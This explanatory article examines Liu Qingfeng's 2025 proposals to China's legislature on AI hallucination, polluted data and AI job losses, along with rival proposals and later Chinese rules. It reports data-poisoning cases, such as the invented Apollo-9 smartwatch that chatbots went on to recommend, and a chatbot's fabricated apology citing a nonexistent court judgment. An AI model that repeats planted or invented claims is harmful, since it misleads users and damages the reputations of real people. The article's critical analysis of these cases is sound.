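# Liu Qingfeng's 2025 proposals to China's legislature on AI hallucination, data pollution and job losses

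## Liu Qingfeng, the Two Sessions and the nine suggestions of March 2025

In March 2025 Liu Qingfeng, chairman of the Chinese AI company iFlytek, submitted nine suggestions on AI policy to China's legislature, the National People's Congress (NPC), where he is a deputy. In one, he called for trustworthy data sources and for the regular removal of false AI-generated content from the internet. In another, he called for special insurance for workers whose jobs AI puts at risk, and for an early-warning system for such job losses.

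Liu put the suggestions forward around the Two Sessions, the annual March meetings of the NPC and the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC), the country's top political advisory body. In 2025 the CPPCC met from 4 to 10 March and the NPC from 5 to 11 March, according to *2025年全国“两会”精神专题学习* (2025), a briefing from Shanghai Jiao Tong University (上海交通大学). Some technology executives hold seats in one of these bodies, and the press reports their proposals each spring.

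### Liu and iFlytek

Liu came to AI through speech synthesis, the production of spoken language by machine, which he worked on as a student at the University of Science and Technology of China. In 1995 the project took first place in a competition under the 863 Programme, the state's high-technology research plan. In his first year as a graduate student he led a team of more than twenty. *刘庆峰对话清北学子* (张, 2026) records this account, which Liu gave to students in Beijing. He also told them that he had dropped a plan to study abroad because leaving would have interrupted the work. He founded a company instead and expected it to turn a profit in two or three years, but it lost money for five, recovered in 2004 and went public in 2008.

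Liu still runs the company. 科大讯飞's annual report, *2025年年度报告* (2026), lists him as the person responsible for the firm. The business newspaper National Business Daily reported that revenue passed 27 billion yuan (about $4 billion) in 2025. It also published an interview with Liu, 李's *暂不必担忧模型的失控，更迫切的问题就在眼前* (2026).

iFlytek long ago outgrew speech software. In 科大讯飞's *2024年度董事会工作报告* (2025) the board divided the business into three parts: AI for particular industries (schools, hospitals, cars, companies, city government), a platform for outside developers, and consumer products. Underneath all three sits Spark, its large language model, the kind of system that generates text after training on enormous amounts of it. At a Beijing trade fair in June 2026 the company was showing education products, translation, office tools and industrial robotics, as 崔 (2026), in *iFlytek showcases latest AI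 products at China Intl Supply Chain Expo*, reported. The board also pointed to an industry count that put iFlytek first in China in 2024 for large-model projects won by tender, both in number and in value. Much of what it sells, then, goes to buyers who purchase through formal bidding, and public policy shapes what schools, hospitals and state firms buy.

### What a deputy's suggestion can do

A suggestion (建议) is a much less formal proposal than a bill (议案). A bill needs the support of a whole delegation or at least 30 deputies, and it must concern something within the NPC's own powers. The session's presidium can refer it to one of the legislature's special committees. A single deputy can file a suggestion on almost any public matter, and nobody votes on it. The staff of the NPC's Standing Committee, which does the legislature's work between annual sessions, pass the suggestion to the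 ministry, court or other body responsible for the subject, which must reply to the deputy.

China's law on deputies sets a deadline of three months for the answer, or six where the matter is broad or difficult. It also requires publication of the summary reports on how the receiving bodies dealt with the year's suggestions. Individual replies are another matter. Ministries post some of them on their websites and leave others out, so an outsider often has to judge a suggestion's fate from later policy, without ever seeing the answer. (The law itself was up for amendment at the March 2025 session.)

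The numbers for that session come from 赵 (2026), in *全国人民代表大会常务委员会工作报告*, the draft text of the work report that Zhao Leji, the Standing Committee's chairman, delivered a year later. Deputies filed 9,160 suggestions during the session, which went to 211 bodies, and 269 bills. All the suggestions had received answers by the time Zhao spoke. The report sorts 8,093 replies by outcome:

| Outcome given in the reply | Replies | Share |
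|---|---|---|
| Problem solved, or suggestion adopted in whole or part | 4,814 | 59.5% |
| Largely solvable within the year | 203 | 2.5% |
| Existing rules already cover it | 866 | 10.7% |
| In a work plan, largely solvable within three years | 163 | 2.0% |
| In a longer-term plan | 57 | 0.7% |
| Hard to solve for now, but useful for reference | 1,870 | 23.1% |
| Impossible under present law, policy or conditions | 120 | 1.5% |

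A suggestion nominally has a better than even chance of success, but a reply of "adopted" would be weak evidence that Liu, or any other deputy, had changed policy. The top category covers full and partial adoption, as well as problems that a ministry had solved, whether or not the deputy's letter had anything to do with it.

In April 2025 the Standing Committee's leaders picked 23 themes, covering 231 suggestions, for special supervision by the NPC's committees. One theme, "AI + manufacturing", went to the industry ministry, and another, the rights of gig and other flexible workers, went to the labour ministry. None of the 23 dealt with false AI content or jobs lost to AI.

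Even so, a suggestion can reach the legislative agenda. 朱 and 马 (2025), in the official Legal Daily, describe the case of Bamo Qubumo, a deputy and scholar of folk literature who in 2023 suggested work on revising the law on intangible cultural heritage. The revision later entered the Standing Committee's legislative plan. Bamo Qubumo's seat on the Standing Committee and expertise in the field may have helped.

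Liu's nine requests were all suggestions, addressed in effect to the ministries. A bill is a more direct route to new legislation, and deputies used five of the 269 bills in 2025 to request a law on artificial intelligence. Zhao counted the subject among those already in a legislative plan. In its programme for 2026, the Standing Committee promised only more research on AI legislation.

### The mood in March 2025

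The session opened a few weeks after DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, had startled the industry at home and abroad with powerful models that anyone could download. The NPC's spokesman, Lou Qinjian, praised DeepSeek's young team at a press conference on 4 March. The next day the education minister, Huai Jinpeng, also cited the company as a sign that Chinese innovation and training were working (zhaorui, 2025, *The Government Work Report Mentioned "artificial Intelligence +" Again*).

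The government work report, which the premier presents to the NPC on its opening day, also promised to continue "AI Plus", a programme first announced in 2024 for putting AI to use across the economy. Bridging News (2025) highlighted the report's support for the wide use of large models and for a new generation of smart devices, including connected electric cars, AI phones, computers and robots. According to 环球网's *两会聚焦:国产算力崛起,AI发展路径渐明* (2025), China's computing capacity for AI grew by 74.1% in 2024, and Alibaba planned to spend more than 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI hardware over three years.

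The worries about AI were newer and less organised. Zhu reported from the Two Sessions, in *The slippery slope*, that more than 249 million people in China were using generative AI products by then. Lan Xi, a well-known internet commentator, had accused DeepSeek of wrecking the Chinese internet with invented history and other fabrications. Tencent had just rewritten its AI assistant's user agreement three times in a week, after users objected to a clause that gave the company a permanent, free licence to their content. Sun reported in *As AI disrupts China jobs, could a dedicated insurance fund protect workers?* that companies were already planning lay-offs as software took over repetitive tasks. Liu was asking for safeguards while the government's main message was to use more AI, faster, and seven of his nine suggestions supported that message.

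### The nine suggestions

zhaorui gave the full list. In plainer words, Liu asked the state to:

1. speed up the building of large models, and an industry around them, on Chinese computing hardware;
2. stop hallucinations (plausible but false output from AI models) from flooding the internet, and build a trustworthy information environment: **the data proposal**;
3. change the way per-head education funding works, so that it pays for AI in education year after year;
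4. define the abilities that people will need in the AI era, and reform training and assessment to match;
5. develop new kinds of AI jobs and improve insurance against unemployment caused by AI: **the jobs proposal**;
6. improve trade-in subsidies and similar policies to help the market for AI devices;
7. write standards for AI in medicine;
8. help older people share in the benefits of AI;
9. use technology to remove barriers for disabled people.

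In the version of the fourth suggestion printed in 科技日报's *两会代表委员共话科普新愿景* (2025), Liu wanted AI skills added to the national curriculum standards and changes to the requirements of the college entrance examination. He argued that the United States and the European Union had already made general AI education compulsory in schools. In the seventh, Liu complained that some AI applications answered medical questions without any professional certification. He proposed technical standards, recognised third-party evaluators, and early trials in selected regions with selected technology companies.

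### Who would gain and who would pay

The first suggestion shows the commercial interest most plainly. Liu asked for special financial support for firms that develop Chinese AI chips and for firms that train large language models on them. He also wanted state-owned enterprises to be encouraged to give those models priority. Liu said that Spark was the only publicly downloadable model in China whose developers had not relied on chips from the American company Nvidia (Ma, 2025, *LLMs using domestic chips need of hour*). By his account, then, his own model was the only one open to the public at the time that would have benefited from the purchasing preference.

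There is still a respectable case for the request. Training on Chinese chips is slow. In the interview with 李 in October 2026, Liu said that a complex mathematical task that Nvidia hardware could finish in a month might be only 80% done after half a year on domestic hardware. A company that trains on Chinese chips accepts a disadvantage its rivals avoid, and a government that wants independence from American suppliers has a reason to help offset it. People with no stake in Spark were asking for similar things. 环球网 reported that Zhang Yunquan, a computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a CPPCC member, called for national computing clusters built on Chinese chips. In that account, he did not ask for a preference in purchasing.

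The third, fourth and sixth suggestions would also bring iFlytek customers. Regular public money for AI in schools would go to companies that sell AI to schools, a new AI curriculum would need teaching materials and devices, and subsidies would make those devices cheaper. In China Daily's *Applications drive iFlytek's smart tech expansion* (2026), Liu claimed that iFlytek had built about 70% of the country's demonstration zones for AI in education, supplied more than 90% of the medical AI applications in 800 counties and districts, and held the largest market share among enterprises owned by the central government. These are a chief executive's claims, made a year and a half after the suggestions, and some of that business may have come later, but they fit the tender rankings for 2024.

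Liu's interest in medical standards is less obvious. iFlytek would have to pay its share of the testing and certification costs, but these requirements would also keep out cheaper products that could not pass. The early trials would need technology companies as partners, and iFlytek is a natural candidate because it already works in county clinics. The suggestions for older and disabled people would probably create some demand for speech and translation products, though Liu's interest there is smaller.

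The data and jobs proposals would instead put new requirements on iFlytek or its potential customers, and neither would have the state buy anything iFlytek is known for selling. Zhu reported that the data proposal would require platforms and regulators to set up systems to manage hallucinated content and clear it out regularly. That would mean work for every company that runs a chatbot, including iFlytek. Sun reported that the jobs proposal would require firms that use AI on a large scale to disclose how many jobs it had displaced and what they planned for the workers. Many such firms are the kind of customer iFlytek wants.

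Liu's company could benefit from both proposals. Insurance for displaced workers might reduce resistance to automation, and stricter accuracy rules could suit a company that sells to hospitals and schools better than one that depends on a free chatbot. But these benefits are indirect and uncertain, while the costs are fairly plain, so sales alone do not explain the two proposals in the way they could explain the request about chips.

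Like Liu, other executives mixed public argument with company business. Lei Jun, the head of Xiaomi, which makes phones and electric cars, brought five proposals to the same session. One called for action against AI-faked faces and voices; the others concerned self-driving cars, the electric-vehicle industry, AI devices and the design of number plates for electric cars. Qi Xiangdong, chairman of the cybersecurity company Qi'anxin, wanted mandatory security requirements for large models and special funds for AI security products. The Two Sessions give executives a public platform, and the ministries that have to reply may well want to hear from industry insiders. The drawback is that the executives' proposals combine expertise with commercial interest.

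Liu submits such a list every year. China Daily's *Suggestions and proposals from tech entrepreneurs* (2022) lists eight suggestions he made in 2022 on AI in education, health care and elderly care, including wider use of new teaching devices in schools. Zhang (2022) added that Liu had urged finance departments, schools and households to put money into those devices, and had cited Anhui, the province where iFlytek has its headquarters, as a model for using AI in local health care. In March 2026 he proposed including AI in basic public health services, according to *AI将成为全民智能助手* (郑 and 杨, 2026). He also raised jobs again that year, higher on his list, and told 李 that a social safety net had been his "No. 1 suggestion" of 2026.

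## Hallucination and polluted data: Liu's proposal and the alternatives

Liu's data proposal depends on the claim that chatbots' false statements persist and reinforce one another. In Zhu's account from the Two Sessions, this "vicious circle" erodes public trust, and it begins because the newest reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, write so coherently that readers struggle to tell invention from fact. Zhu appears to have taken part of this account from the China Internet Network Information Center, a state body that tracks internet use, so some of the wording may not be Liu's. But the suggestion's title also focuses on the flood of false text more than on any single wrong answer.

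### How an error comes back looking confirmed

The circle has four steps.

1. A model invents something. It builds sentences by choosing probable words one after another, and it can't reliably tell a true continuation from a false one. Shi Lin of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, told a forum that a model doesn't correct a wrong word once it has chosen it, so the error grows. Ma Jun (2025) reported the discussion in *环球时报研究院邀请多位专家聚焦讨论*.
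2. Somebody publishes the text on a news site, a forum or social media.
3. Another model takes it in. This can happen within hours, because many chatbots pull fresh material from the web, as the World Internet Conference (2026) explained. It can also happen months later, when a developer trains a new model on recently collected pages.
4. The second model repeats the error to a user, who now seems to have two sources that agree.

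In early July 2025 Chinese media reported that DeepSeek had apologised to the actor Wang Yibo for linking him to a criminal case. DeepSeek's chatbot, not the company, had written the apology, which included a nonexistent court judgment, and several outlets ran the story without checking it. The OECD's *AI-Generated Misinformation About Wang Yibo Highlights Risks of Model Hallucination* (2025) collects the press coverage. One article, from National Business Daily, described a loop in which false content passes from AI to the media and back to AI. It also put the price of buying a place in chatbots' recommendations at 13,800 yuan (about $1,900). The OECD's summaries of the articles are AI-generated, so the details may be unreliable, but the headlines agree that the apology was fake and that the press had reported it as real.

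The coverage gives stronger evidence that the falsehood was invented and published than that other models then repeated it. Better evidence of such repetition comes from data poisoning, where people plant falsehoods on purpose. China Media Project's *AI poisoning* (2026) describes a demonstration for the state broadcaster CCTV, in which an industry insider used software bought online to invent a smartwatch, the Apollo-9. The insider spread made-up specifications and reviews by fictitious customers and experts. A popular chatbot soon recommended the watch, and three days later several platforms did so without prompting.

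*莫让AI成为操纵市场的工具！*, a commentary in Economic Daily, describes a similar case involving shares, in which groups of accounts posted false claims that listed companies owned stakes in DeepSeek. Chatbots repeated the claims, people circulated screenshots of the answers, and the companies had to publish denials. The writer then asked a model about one of the supposed investments and still got the wrong answer.

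Liu's suggestion mainly concerned unintended errors. But a search tool that repeats a planted review will probably repeat an accidental falsehood too, and the speed of the Apollo-9 case suggests that AI errors published online can reappear in later AI answers without anyone training a new model.

### What Liu wanted, and who would run it

Zhu lists four measures. The first is a "safe, trustworthy, and dynamically updated information source and knowledge database", which chatbots could consult before the open web and developers could use for training. The second is credibility labels, which would let readers and search tools give more weight to some sources. Zhu doesn't say who would run the database or the labels.

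The other two are the management systems and regular clear-outs that Liu wanted from regulators and technology platforms. Zhu doesn't say how Liu would have divided the work, but platforms could search the content they hold, and regulators could set the standard and check compliance.

Who runs the source base matters a good deal. Guo (2025), in *Rapid development of AI leads to "information pollution"*, recommended greater use of authentic news data from professional producers. An April 2026 commentary in China Daily proposed that model developers grade their own sources and favour credible ones. Newsrooms have experience in checking facts, but a source base that automatically trusted the press could have admitted the Wang Yibo apology. Grading by developers would avoid a single central judge, but each company would be assessing the quality of its own product.

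By June 2025, Wu Shenkuo, a legal scholar at Beijing Normal University, had used wording close to Liu's. At the forum Ma Jun covered, Wu said China should create a safe, trustworthy and dynamically updated base of sources and knowledge, and should clear out hallucinated data in regular campaigns. Ma Jun does not connect this with Liu. Wu may have borrowed the phrases, or both may have used language already common among specialists. Similar wording in a later policy document would therefore be weak evidence of Liu's influence.

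### An illustrative calculation

Some simple arithmetic shows why Liu wanted cleansing as well as better models. The numbers are illustrative and come from no measurement.

Suppose that 2% of the statements in a body of text are false. In each round, AI-written text replaces 20% of the whole. The AI text repeats the existing errors and makes 10% of the remaining statements false. If *f* is the false share before a round, the share afterwards is:

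0.8*f* + 0.2 × [*f* + 0.1 × (1 − *f*)] = 0.98*f* + 0.02

The false share rises from 2% to about 4%, then to about 6%, and keeps rising because nothing in the example removes errors. If somebody corrects half of all errors at the end of each round, the formula becomes 0.49*f* + 0.01 and the share stays near 2%.

| Assumption | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 4.0% | 5.9% | 19.9% |
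| Models falsify 5% instead of 10% | 3.0% | 4.0% | 11.4% |
| Half of all errors corrected each round | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Models falsify 1% and correct half the errors they meet | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

Halving the rate at which models invent false claims only slows the build-up. Regular cleansing stops it, as does the combination in the last row, where models are accurate and also correct many of the errors they read, so nobody has to clean the web. Evidence is needed to tell which of these cases is closer to reality. People also correct errors on their own, and much AI text never reaches a searchable page, so the real build-up could be far slower than in the first row.

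### Zhou Hongyi's case for tolerance

Zhou Hongyi, founder of the cybersecurity company 360 and a member of the CPPCC, proposed "moderate tolerance" of hallucination at the same session. According to zhaorui, Zhou regards hallucination as innate to large models, impossible to eliminate, and the source of their creativity and imagination, which have value in research and the arts. In medicine, law and finance, where mistakes do more harm, developers can use retrieval, in which the system checks its answer against a professional knowledge base or current web pages.

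Zhou therefore wanted regulators to borrow the "safe harbour" principle from copyright law, under which a platform isn't liable for infringing uploads by its users if it removes them after notice. A company whose model made an ordinary mistake would get the chance to fix it before the authorities shut down the service. "You can't shut them down with every mistake or piece of misinformation," Zhou told Zhu. The summary in China Daily's *Two sessions* (2025), which appeared on the CPPCC's website, adds that more Chinese firms could repeat DeepSeek's success if they had room for error.

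This is a strong argument against punishing every false statement. If every model produces some, a regulator with that power could close any company it liked, and a start-up would find a suspension harder to survive than Tencent would. A Chinese court has since shown similar restraint. In June 2025 a man named Liang asked a chatbot about a university for a relative who was applying, and it described a campus that did not exist. When challenged, it promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. Liang sued the developer for 9,999 yuan and lost. Huanqiu's *如果生成内容有误,我将赔偿您10万元* reports the Hangzhou Internet Court's reasoning that an AI system has no legal personality, so its promise did not bind the company.

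Several academics also favour tolerance, but would vary it by use. Yu Guoming, Jin Liping and Su Fang (2026) argue for this in *大模型幻觉的表现特征、效应争议及潜在价值*. At the forum, Zhu Xufeng of Tsinghua University compared a chatbot's inventions in casual use to a friend's boasting, and contrasted them with errors in a court judgment or a diagnosis. Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law thought the root of the problem was people giving models unsuitable work and then not checking it. In finance and medicine, Zhang said, a human should make the final decision.

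Retrieval is the weaker part of Zhou's case. In February 2025 Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, presented as fact an April Fool's joke about microscopic bees powering computers. Shao (2025) opens *New sources of inaccuracy?* with this example and also warns of retrieval from conflicting or poisoned sources. The Apollo-9 watch probably reached users through retrieval too. A hospital system that searches only a vetted medical library is much safer, but somebody has to vet the library, which brings Zhou close to Liu's first measure. Zhu mentions no demand from Liu for shutdowns either. Zhou and Liu differ mostly over how much routine work a company should have to do before anyone complains.

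### Can models invent less and stay useful?

Zhou's other premise, that a hard push for accuracy would reduce creativity, is partly right for a single model. Developers can adjust its "temperature", a setting that controls how readily it picks less probable words. Yu, Jin and Su describe this as a way to trade accuracy against creativity. This trade-off does not mean that a more accurate model must be less creative.

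In a University of Hong Kong test, Jiang Zhenhui and colleagues put questions to 37 Chinese and American systems: 20 general-purpose models, 15 reasoning models and two integrated systems. The full report is *警惕 AI“信口开河”*, and HKU Business School's *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models* summarises the test in English.

Some questions tested factual accuracy, for instance by asking for three real academic references or by falsely assuming that someone could have owned an iPhone in 2000. One wrong answer recommended an "iPhone 2" from 2001. Other questions tested faithfulness to the user's instructions or to a supplied text, for instance by asking for a short essay in which the word "tree" appeared exactly three times. The researchers gave one or zero for questions with a single right answer and partial credit where there were several items to check. They then put the results on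 a common scale, where higher is better.

| Model | Facts | Faithfulness | Overall | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (thinking mode) | 72 | 100 | 86 | 1 |
| Claude 4 Opus (thinking mode) | 73 | 92 | 83 | 3 |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 57 | 88 | 73 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49 | 80 | 65 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52 | 68 | 60 | 20 |
| 360 Zhinao 2-o1 | 49 | 60 | 55 | 25 |
| Spark 4.0 Ultra | 19 | 64 | 41 | 37 |

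These scores come from questions designed to make models err, so Spark's 19 doesn't mean that 81% of its everyday statements were false. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones have since replaced the leaders.

The spread in results is still useful. Systems that people could buy at the same time differed by a factor of nearly four on facts, and leading general-purpose models, rather than cautious specialist ones, took the top places. The researchers didn't score creativity, so the test can't rule out some loss of it. But the results don't support the idea that a company must choose between a capable model and a truthful one, and they suggest that many developers had a lot of room to improve.

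The evidence on whether reasoning models hallucinate more is mixed. TechNode's *DeepSeek's popularity fuels concerns over misinformation* (2025) cited a benchmark from the company Vectara on which DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, hallucinated 14.3% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 only 3.9%. Jiang and colleagues concluded that reasoning models did comparatively well, but their own table is less clear. Thinking mode raised Claude 4 Opus's score by three points but lowered Grok 3's by seven. R1 was slightly better than V3 on facts and much worse on faithfulness. Vectara's result is consistent with that faithfulness gap, because its benchmark checks whether a summary sticks to its source document.

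iFlytek's Spark came last. Liu was asking for tighter management of a fault that Liu's own product showed more than any other in the test. Zhou, whose company's model finished in the lower half, was asking for leniency.

### Lei Jun's law and Li Dongsheng's labels

Lei Jun and Li Dongsheng, the chairman of the electronics company TCL, were more concerned with people who use AI to deceive. Fu reports for the Financial Associated Press that Lei objected to faked faces and voices because the raw material is easy to get, the tools require little skill, the culprits can hide easily, and the damage to a reputation may be irreparable. According to Science and Technology Daily (2025), Lei asked for a law on this single issue to set the limits of acceptable use, better rules of evidence for infringement claims, and heavier criminal penalties. He also wanted the state to help platforms develop detection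 tools.

A narrow law has advantages because a fake endorsement has a victim and usually a culprit, and courts are used to dealing with both. Zhu mentions fraudsters who imitated Elon Musk and the infectious-disease specialist Zhang Wenhong. But a hallucination may have no culprit, and neither the Apollo-9 reviews nor the DeepSeek apology required imitating anyone's face or voice.

Li wanted companies that offer deepfake tools to label what those tools produce, platforms to mark such content when they publish it, and the state to set technical standards and penalties. The penalties could include fines or the loss of a company's qualifications. Li suggested that the government might announce the penalties some time before enforcing them, so that firms could prepare.

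A big advantage of labeling content by origin is that nobody has to decide what is true. Zhang Linghan made this point at the forum about the labels that China already required. If labels survive copying, developers can also use them to keep AI text out of training data, which would break the loop at its third step. But forgers won't label their work, and a reader who sees a label still doesn't know whether the statement is false. Liu also supports such labels. At a copyright conference in Hefei in August 2025, he said that anyone could use AI-generated content but that "it must be strictly labeled". China IPR reported the remark and added that iFlytek was developing digital watermarks.

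Fu counted nearly ten deputies and CPPCC members who had made proposals on false AI content, deepfakes and related risks. Zhong Zheng, chief financial officer of the appliance maker Midea, asked for compulsory warnings on AI-generated videos and for review by both software and people.

### Does recycled text make later models worse?

The training half of Liu's loop is harder to establish than the search half. Shao calls it "possibly degenerative" and points to 2024 work by Shumailov and colleagues on "model collapse", the decline of models trained on other models' output when fresh human writing runs short. That work showed that collapse can happen under particular conditions, but commercial developers can choose what they train on and have a strong reason to avoid material that makes their products worse.

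In August 2025 a Chinese ministry warned of "recursive pollution", in which false AI content enters the training data of later models and the errors compound. Zou (2025), in *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says*, reported that the ministry also cited research in which training data containing 0.01% false text raised harmful outputs by 11.2%. That figure is a good reason to guard training data against tampering, but it concerns the effect of contaminated data on a model's answers and does not show that models decline from one generation to the next.

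In Ma Jun's report of the forum, Shi Lin expected hallucinated text on the web to pollute training sets and hold back later models. Another participant said that public web pages were poor training material anyway, full of errors and advertising, and that developers were paying more attention to better data. The same speaker noted that developers already use synthetic data on purpose, such as simulated examples that follow the laws of physics and can teach a robot to catch a ball. Machine-made data can evidently help when it is checked against something outside the model, a safeguard that unchecked hallucinations lack.

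So the case for public action is stronger for search than for training. Bad training text harms the developer that uses it, and that developer can filter it out. But a polluted web harms everyone who searches it, and no single company has much reason to pay to clean it up.

### Who decides what is credible

Cleansing is risky even with an honest checker, because when most of the text is true, a low rate of false alarms can remove many true statements. If 200 of 10,000 statements are false, as in the calculation above, a checker that catches half of the false ones and wrongly flags 2% of the true ones will remove 100 false statements and 196 true ones.

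In China, who would do the checking is also a problem. Some cases look easy. Sixth Tone's *Death, Bans, and Fines* describes a list, published by the internet regulator, of fake stories generated by AI. One claimed that 5.2% of the generation born after 1980 had died by 2024, and another that a fruit seller had been fined 1.4 million yuan for lacking a licence. The state has the records needed to refute such stories, and readers are better off with the correction.

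But the same state also decides what people may say about its conduct. *Controlling information in the age of AI* compares the answers of three Chinese chatbots on sensitive subjects. When asked about the detention camps for Uyghurs in Xinjiang, Alibaba's Qwen called the reports "baseless speculation", and Baidu's Ernie described investigations by the media and human-rights groups as "rumours" from hostile forces. DeepSeek more often refused to answer. A credibility system built on official judgements could rank those investigations as pollution and the denials as trusted knowledge. Chatbots that retrieve information from an approved base would then give more consistent but less truthful answers.

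The category can also include harmless content such as parody, which a regular cleansing would then remove. Shi Lin's examples of polluting content included a scene in which Lin Daiyu, the frail heroine of one classic Chinese novel, uproots a willow tree, a feat performed by a brawny monk in another. Shi conceded that such content does no direct damage but feared that it might distort what the next generation knows.

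Liu could reply that Chinese regulators already censor the web, with or without a hallucination policy, and that patients still need correct drug doses. That is a fair defence of a limited scheme for subjects such as medicine, court rulings and company accounts, where outsiders can check an entry against evidence, but a poor defence of cleansing the internet in general. Zhu's account mentions no right of appeal and no public record of removals, and without them outsiders could not tell whether deleted material was false.

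## What China has since done about false AI content and training data

By December 2026 the Chinese authorities had acted on labels, training data and the removal of false content, though much of this work was under way before March 2025. They had not set up the national base of trusted sources or the credibility labels that Liu asked for. His other two remedies were management systems for hallucinated content and regular clear-outs. The table matches the main measures with the closest of his four remedies.

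| Measure | Issuer and date | What it asks, and of whom | Nearest remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling rules | Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and three other bodies, March 2025 | AI services mark their output, platforms check for marks, users declare AI content | Credibility labels, loosely |
| Training-data standard | Market regulator and standards administration, April 2025 | Developers record and screen their sources | Source base |
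| Campaign against AI misuse | CAC, April 2025 | AI services and platforms correct listed faults and remove illegal content | Management systems, clear-outs |
| Dataset programmes | National Data Administration and others, from before March 2025 | Ministries and companies build better training sets | Source base |
| Warning on data pollution | Ministry of State Security, August 2025 | Advice only | Clear-outs |
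| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | National cybersecurity standards committee, September 2025 | Voluntary guidance for developers and providers | Management systems |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | NPC Standing Committee, October 2025 | The state supports training data and supervises AI risks | Source base, management systems |

### Labels that show origin

The labelling rules could be mistaken for a quick response to Liu because they are dated 7 March 2025, in the middle of the NPC session. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, issued the *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) jointly with the industry ministry, the public security ministry and the broadcasting regulator. The rules took effect on 1 September.

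But the drafting of the labeling rules had begun long before Liu's proposals. Zhang Linghan pointed out at the forum Ma Jun covered that China had required labels on some synthetic content since January 2023. In August 2023 a standards committee circulated a draft guide under which a notice such as "AI-Generated" would fill at least 0.3% of the screen or be at least 20 pixels high, according to Akin Gump's *Technical Committee Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standards* (2023). The CAC opened the draft rules for comment in September 2024, according to Xinhua's *China proposes new regulation on labeling AI-generated content* (2024). The accompanying mandatory technical standard, GB 45438-2025, came out on 28 February 2025, five days before the NPC opened.

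Liu's suggestion therefore cannot have led to the rules. In its explanation, reposted by zgm.cn, the regulator mentions broad public calls for faster legislation and firmer duties on platforms, which are too general to attribute to any one deputy.

Under the rules, an AI service has to add a mark that people can see or hear. It also has to put a hidden one in the file's metadata, giving the provider's name or code and a content number. Platforms then check what users upload:

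- If the metadata identifies the file as AI-made, the platform tells readers so.
- If the metadata is silent but the user declares AI content, the notice says that the content may be AI-made.
- If the platform finds only traces of AI generation, it marks the content as suspected.

The labelling rules have gaps. A user can ask for a copy without the visible mark by accepting responsibility for labelling it, and the provider then has to keep a log for at least six months. Text loses its file metadata when someone pastes it into a forum, so the platform has to rely on the user's honesty or its own detection, which is a weak defence against professionals. Li Siyu (2026), in *生成式人工智能可能引发的舆论风险及防范对策*, describes a company in Nanchang whose automated system produced 4,000 to 7,000 false stories a day at its peak, before the police caught it in 2024.

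Even if everyone complied, the mark would not give readers the guide to credibility that Liu wanted. An accurate AI translation of a court judgment would carry the mark and a rumour typed by hand would not, so readers who relied on it to judge credibility would distrust the translation and accept the rumour. A credibility label would require someone to rate sources on their record, whatever tool they used to write, and none of the official measures in the table assigns that job.

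### Better training data, but no national source base

The training-data standard, GB/T 45652-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It covers pre-training, in which a model first learns from large amounts of text, and the fine-tuning that adapts it afterwards. Developers should record where the data came from, including web addresses and the names of datasets and organisations, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Data Security Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-training Standards*. A developer that finds a bad source can use this record to trace and remove the data that came from it.

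Work on this standard also began before Liu's suggestion, since the committee published a draft in the spring of 2024. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the draft in *Cybersecurity Technology*. It noted that "safety" there meant both preventing disinformation and censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. An outsider could not tell whether a developer that reports "safe" training data under such a definition had checked the facts, the politics or both.

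The "/T" in the standard's number means that it is recommended, not mandatory. But it has more force than that suggests, because a companion standard on generative AI services refers developers to it, according to CSET's translation. The companion supports the filing process for services that can shape public opinion. CSET doubted that regulators could enforce the companion's stricter demands, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release products quickly (*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2025).

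China's interim measures on generative AI, already in force since August 2023, require providers to take effective steps to make their output more accurate and reliable. This duty, which Workers' Daily (2026) quotes in *“AI幻觉”一本正经地胡编乱造，侵权责任谁担？*, is binding but sets no error rate.

The state has also tried to increase the supply of good data. The National Data Administration began a cross-ministry programme for high-quality datasets in February 2025, and the State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 called for more of them. By 2026 the Chinese Internet Basic Corpus, a shared body of text for training, had reached its fourth version. The translator David Cowhig described its purpose as partly ideological. Article 20 of the amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, commits the state to developing training-data resources and strengthening the monitoring of AI risks. The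 article, which Cowhig translated in *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law* (2026), does not require companies to verify facts.

Liu also wanted chatbots to consult his proposed source base as they answered, so that corrections could reach users without a model being retrained. None of these programmes created such a national base.

### Campaigns and warnings

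The CAC's 2025 campaign came closest to the clear-outs Liu proposed. It ran for three months in two stages, the first aimed at AI products and the second at harmful content made with them, such as rumours and impersonation. Two items in its notice bear directly on Liu's proposal. One was the use of false material scraped from the web as training data, and failure to check and clean training data regularly. The other was hallucination in services that answer questions on subjects such as medicine and finance.

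In June the CAC reported that it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products and removed more than 960,000 items. Those items included many kinds of illegal content, so the total does not show how many unintended errors the campaign caught. The campaign was also temporary, while Liu wanted the work to be routine.

Liu could have influenced the details. The CAC named AI misuse as a campaign theme in February, before the Two Sessions, but published the specific points about training data in late April, some weeks after his suggestion.

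In August 2025, the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency, warned of "recursive pollution". It also recommended regular cleaning and repair of contaminated data, in language close to Liu's, but the advice was not binding. In China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), the minister, Chen Yixin, warned that hostile forces were using AI to spread political rumours cheaply and on a large scale. Because such activity is the ministry's main concern, it will look for planted falsehoods long before it looks for accidental chatbot errors, such as a wrong drug dose.

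The AI Safety Governance Framework is broader but also voluntary. Its first version, from September 2024, already listed false training data and poisoning as risks, so the 2025 revision is poor evidence of Liu's influence.

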